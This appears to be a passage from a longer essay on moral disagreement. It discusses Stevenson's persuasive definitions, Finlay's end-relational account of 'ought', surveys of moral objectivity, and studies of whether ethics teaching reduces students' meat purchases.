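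Feigl's list is useful, but "persuasion" covers very different things. Hearing the birds gives Asha an experience to reflect on, and she may decide that she values the field more if it stays wild. If Beth instead weeps until Asha gives in, Asha may agree to leave the field alone without caring about the birds. Stevenson imagined the sympathetic man describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to share his sympathy. Stevenson admitted that this isn't a rational method, but he saw no reason to scorn it, because he thought people's characters grow only through contact of this kind.

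People can also persuade each other by redefining words. Stevenson's example is a community in which "cultured" means well read and acquainted with the arts, and is always a compliment. Then somebody who values imagination more than reading says that the *true* meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. He is trying to shift people's admiration from one quality to another by changing what the compliment applies to, and hasn't discovered anything about the word. Stevenson called this a persuasive definition, and thought that "true" and "real" are often signs of one. Beth would be using one if she told Asha that *real* ownership means looking after a place.

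If the sisters only compared their values, neither would be trying to change the other's mind or reach a deal. Asha would say that she wants a crop and how much she would give up for it, and Beth would say the same about the birds. Each would try to understand the other, and could be wrong about the other or about herself. They wouldn't even be disagreeing in attitude in Stevenson's sense, which requires that neither person be content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

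Comparing values often helps with bargaining. If Beth learns that Asha wants only enough apples to make cider for her family, Beth may offer her a row of trees along the road, where no nightingale nests. This could suit both of them better than dividing the field in half. But bargaining also depends on what each will do if there is no deal. If Asha can wait ten years and Beth can't, Asha may get most of the field, whether or not apples are more worth wanting than nightingales. Arguing differs from both comparing and bargaining because each sister gives the other something to assess, such as a fact about the soil or a conflict between two things the other wants. Comparing values may also reveal such a conflict, so people often move between these activities without noticing.

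### When both people speak truly

Frank is cutting down a tree so that it will fall on his neighbour's house, because he blames the neighbour for poisoning his dog. Dora tells him that he ought to stop, and Frank replies that he ought to go on. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, thinks Dora means that Frank ought to stop in order to avoid damaging the house, while Frank means that he ought to go on in order to get revenge. Both may be right about what serves these ends. But by leaving the ends unstated, they also express preferences. Dora prefers that Frank stop and Frank prefers to go on, and these preferences can't both be satisfied.

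Finlay's view is close to Stevenson's, with two differences. Stevenson thought that the power to express and influence attitudes had become part of the meaning of words like "good", whereas Finlay thinks it comes only from how people use them. Finlay also doesn't require, for disagreement, that someone want to change the other person's attitude, so Dora and Frank still disagree if Dora gives up on Frank and walks away.

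Finlay argues that everybody needs an explanation like this, including philosophers who think moral truths don't depend on ends. His main example involves two people who want the same thing. A kidnapper makes Angie choose one of two six-chambered revolvers, aim it at her own head and fire once. The left-hand gun holds one round and the right-hand gun holds three, so on her information she has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving with the left and a 3 in 6 chance with the right. She concludes that she ought to use the left. Another captive, Bertie, knows that five people have already fired the left-hand gun and survived, and that nobody has spun the cylinder since, so the next shot from it will be fatal. He whispers that she ought to use the right.

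Bertie doesn't dispute Angie's calculation. Given what she knew, the left-hand gun was the better choice. He also isn't claiming that the right-hand gun will save her, since there is an even chance that it will kill her too. So they seem to make two compatible claims, each true relative to the speaker's information, yet Bertie disagrees with her. Finlay's explanation is that Angie expresses a preference for using the left-hand gun and Bertie expresses a preference for her using the right.

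Bertie seems to disagree with Angie, but she doesn't seem to disagree with him, because she would abandon her view as soon as she heard his. The explanation also fits this asymmetry, whereas a contradiction between their claims would be mutual.

Finlay uses the case to distinguish disagreements about what to do for a given end with given information, about what to do for that end regardless of what people know, and simply about what to do. A detective who later learns all the facts could sensibly tell Angie either that she was right to choose the left-hand gun, given what she knew, or that she turned out to be mistaken, because these are answers to different questions. Similarly, Beth can agree with Asha that anyone who wants apples from this field should plant in November, and still object to the planting.

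Angie and Bertie's disagreement is easier to settle than Frank and Dora's. Angie wants the best information she can get because it will help her survive, so she has every reason to give way to Bertie. Frank has no similar reason to give way to Dora, since he prefers his own end to hers. Finlay's account explains why Frank and Dora disagree, but it provides no standard for determining which of them is right.

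### A dispute about the word "ought"?

Some philosophers, including Plunkett and Sundell, suggest that people in Frank and Dora's position may be disagreeing about how to use the word "ought". Each is promoting a standard for the word, as the man in Stevenson's story promoted a new meaning for "culture". In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay (2017) accepts that people often do this, but he denies that it is what they mainly disagree about, since Dora is worried about the house rather than how Frank uses a word.

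Finlay supports this with cases in which people have one of the two kinds of disagreement without the other. For example, two people who both oppose a politician's plan to deport migrants might disagree about how he should talk. One wants him to keep saying that migrants ought to be deported, because it will alienate reasonable voters, and the other wants him to stop, because it stirs up hatred. They disagree about what he should say, but not about whether migrants ought to be deported.

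He also points out that philosophers have paid little attention to *agreement* between people with different standards. Suppose Tom goes by the largest total well-being and Eve goes by equality, and helping Red now does better by both standards. Both will say that they ought to help Red. They seem to agree, even though they state different facts on Finlay's theory and would still disagree about which standard to adopt. Finlay can say that they agree in preferring that Red get the help. This seems right, and it explains why people with very different ultimate values can often work together.

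### "That's false"

The most serious objection to Finlay's account is that people who disagree about what someone ought to do usually think they are contradicting each other. Moral disagreement doesn't sound like a mere difference in preferences. If I say that Elmer ought to receive the inheritance, you can naturally reply, "That's false." But if I say that I'd prefer Mexican food for dinner, "That's false" is a very strange way to tell me that you'd prefer Thai.

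In 2010, Finlay and Gunnar Björnsson suggested that someone who replies "that's false" is rejecting what the sentence would mean if they had said it themselves. You would be denying that Elmer's getting the money serves *your* end. Finlay has since stopped relying on this, partly because it implies that people can reply "that's false" in cases where they can't. For example, if you don't prefer Mexican food, "I prefer that we have Mexican food" would be false coming from you, but you still can't reply "that's false" when I say it.

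He now thinks that people don't notice that "ought" is relative to an end. Everybody knows that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so nobody is confused about the restaurant. But people who argue about what someone ought to do often share an end and disagree about how to achieve it, and it is hard to tell when this is the case. So they naturally assume that they are disputing a single claim, even when they aren't.

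This is plausible as psychology, but it implies that Frank and Dora do disagree yet are mistaken about what they disagree about. A critic can reply, as Wei Dai did to Muehlhauser, that what people *intend* to say should count for something. If Dora intends to say that Frank ought to stop, regardless of anyone's ends, then that may be what she says, whether or not it is true. Finlay has to show that her use of the word fixes its meaning despite her assumptions about it, as his comparison with motion was meant to illustrate.

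Finlay also cites evidence that people aren't consistent about this. In experiments by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, people judged that two speakers disagreed, and that it was appropriate to answer "no", even when they were reluctant to say that either speaker had to be wrong. Finlay admits that it is awkward to say both that people don't notice the relativity of "ought" and that they are sensitive to it. He suggests that awareness of it varies between people and can be partly tacit. This suggestion is consistent with the mixed results, but it would also be consistent with almost any other results.

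### Do people think that one side must be wrong?

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people treat moral claims as objective. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people statements about science, morality, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed, and asked whether that person was mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was.

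On average, people treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and clearly more objective than statements about conventions or taste. But their answers varied a lot by issue. They were much more likely to treat a claim as objective if it condemned something like robbing a bank than if it concerned abortion. People who based their moral views on religion also tended to treat them as more objective.

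Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright worried that earlier studies hadn't measured what philosophers mean by objectivity, so they designed a new survey. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they reported that most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own moral beliefs and on the beliefs that dominate their culture.

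The two studies seem to point in opposite directions, but they asked different questions in different ways. Lance Bush and David Moss offered a more basic criticism in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), arguing that most participants don't interpret such questions as the researchers intend. For example, someone might call a claim about abortion "an opinion" because people argue about it, not because she thinks there is no truth about it. She might also say, out of politeness or because she thinks nobody can know, that neither person in a disagreement is mistaken.

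If Bush and Moss are right, these surveys give little support to any view about what people mean by moral claims. If an ideal survey found that everybody thinks robbing a bank is objectively wrong, this would count against a simple form of the second step of the three-step position, but Finlay could still say that people had misunderstood their own words, and Mackie could say that they were all mistaken. The survey also wouldn't show what people think about terminal goals, because someone can be sure that robbing banks is wrong without having any view on whether people ought to want knowledge for its own sake.

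David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. On a separate question, about 69 per cent favoured the view that moral judgments can be true or false, and 21 per cent favoured noncognitivism.

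These figures show that scepticism about moral truth is a minority view among philosophers. They don't show how many philosophers believe in a correct terminal goal, because a realist might believe in moral truths only about how people should treat each other. Finlay's kind of theory seems to be less popular still. When he informally polled the audience at a metaethics workshop in 2016, he estimated that fewer than 5 per cent had any sympathy with the idea that people use the same moral sentences to say different things. One such poll isn't strong evidence, but Finlay had no reason to exaggerate how unpopular the idea was.

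### Students who ate less meat

Even if people can't say what they are disagreeing about, we can test whether moral arguments change what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer did this in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video and met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts for campus purchases by 495 of the students.

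Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Most earlier research had relied on what people said about their own behaviour, so the receipts are an improvement. But the researchers had receipts for only about a third of the students, and they couldn't tell which part of the teaching had caused the change.

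In a second study, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers had 730 students in three classes read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discuss it in small groups. Half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The proportion who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the teaching to 54 per cent a few days after it, and the film made no detectable difference to this. Among 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99, while it stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't had the teaching. The film may have had some effect on purchases. The comparison with untaught students is weaker than the one in the first study because they came from outside the three classes, where everyone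 studied the argument.

Together, the studies are good evidence that a short course of reading and discussion can change behaviour, at least for a while, but they don't show that it changed anybody's terminal goals. Rachels's argument combines a principle, that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, with claims about how farms treat animals. A student who already cared about animals might have learned how much pigs suffer, which would change a factual belief. Another might have known this already but never connected it with a principle she accepted. A third might have begun to care about animals for their own sake. All three would buy fewer burgers and might give the same answer on the questionnaire.

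*Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) tested a purely factual talk. It reported that students randomly assigned to hear 50 minutes on how eating meat affects the climate and people's health reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. The change was about as large as the one in the first ethics study. The students could have acted on this information without changing their terminal goals, since most people already want to be healthy and to live on a habitable planet.

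To detect a change in a terminal goal, researchers would need to measure both what students believe about farms and how much they care about animals, before and after the class. The best evidence would come from students who already knew the facts, learned nothing new about what their other values imply, and still came to care more. Even their change might have come from wanting to agree with friends in the discussion group, or from liking the teacher, rather than from the argument.
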